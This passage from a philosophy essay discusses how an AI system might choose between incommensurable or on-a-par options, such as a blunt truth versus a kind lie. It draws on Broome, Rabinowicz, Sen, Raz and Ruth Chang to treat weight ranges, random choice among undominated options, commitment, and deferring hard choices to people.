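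Sets of weights don't explain why options are unranked. A follower of Broome can read the range of weights as vagueness about which one is correct. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, which fits parity, one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each weighting then stands for one permissible preference. Someone who agrees with Spizzirri's reading of Berlin might object that every total in the table already uses a common scale. Sets of weights represent the pattern of judgments correctly, but only by combining many rankings, each of which this critic would reject.

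### Choosing without ranking

Spizzirri accepts that a system can keep values separate while it describes the options, but he thinks the problem returns when the system has to act, because it must then choose among options that no other option beats. It could apply an implicit weighting, which he calls "smuggling commensuration back in". It could choose arbitrarily, which he thinks abandons the claim that the system is aligned. Or it could ask a person every time, which he considers unworkable on a large scale.

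But a system can choose an option without ranking it above the others. The economist Amartya Sen uses "maximization" for a rule that requires only choosing an option that isn't worse than any other. If the blunt truth and the lie are the only options in the table, and neither is worse than the other, a system that follows this rule could toss a coin. It would toss the coin again if the lie were made slightly kinder, whereas that change could settle the choice if the system were relying on a hidden weighting.

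An arbitrary last step does not make the whole choice arbitrary. The system would never choose the ordinary lie when the kinder one was available, or either lie when it could tell the truth tactfully. Its values determine which options remain, and it picks at random only among those. The choice is therefore much less arbitrary than Spizzirri's objection suggests, although even this much arbitrariness may be unacceptable when the stakes are high.

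Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can be rational. Raz thinks it can be, even when the options are incomparable. For example, if a pear and a banana are incomparable, someone who wants the pear can rationally take it. Chang replies that if wanting the pear matters, the comparison should already have included it, so counting it afterward counts it twice. She thinks rational choice requires some positive relation between the options, which is one reason she believes in parity. When options are on a par, she thinks people can commit to one and so create a new reason to choose it, as when someone commits to the financial security of a legal career. People can also drift into an option without committing to it, for example because it will please their parents.

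Commitment also helps with a problem about repeated choices. Suppose an assistant plans to tell the kinder lie. It could switch to the blunt truth, which isn't worse, and later to the ordinary lie, which isn't worse than the blunt truth. Each switch is permissible, but the assistant ends up with something worse than its original plan. On Chang's view, a commitment gives a person a reason to stick with the first choice. Broome thinks that choosing one career over another includes choosing it over worse versions of the other, so a person who later takes a worse version has to disown the earlier choice. A developer could write a similar rule requiring the assistant to remember the options it has turned down and refuse anything worse than one of them.

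It is less clear what it would mean for a chatbot to commit to something, or whether its users would want it to. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Chang proposes that AI systems learn to recognize hard choices and present them to people. She thinks that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts their value, and that acting on this distortion at scale becomes misalignment.

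Spizzirri considers this solution unworkable, but a system wouldn't have to ask about everything. It could ask only when options are unranked and the choice is important, and a chatbot is already talking to someone who can answer. How often it asks would depend largely on the range of weights. If honesty's weight in the table could only be between 0.55 and 0.6, the blunt truth would beat both lies and the system would have nothing to ask. If the weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, even the tactful truth would be unranked against the other three options. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which conflicts people get to resolve for themselves.
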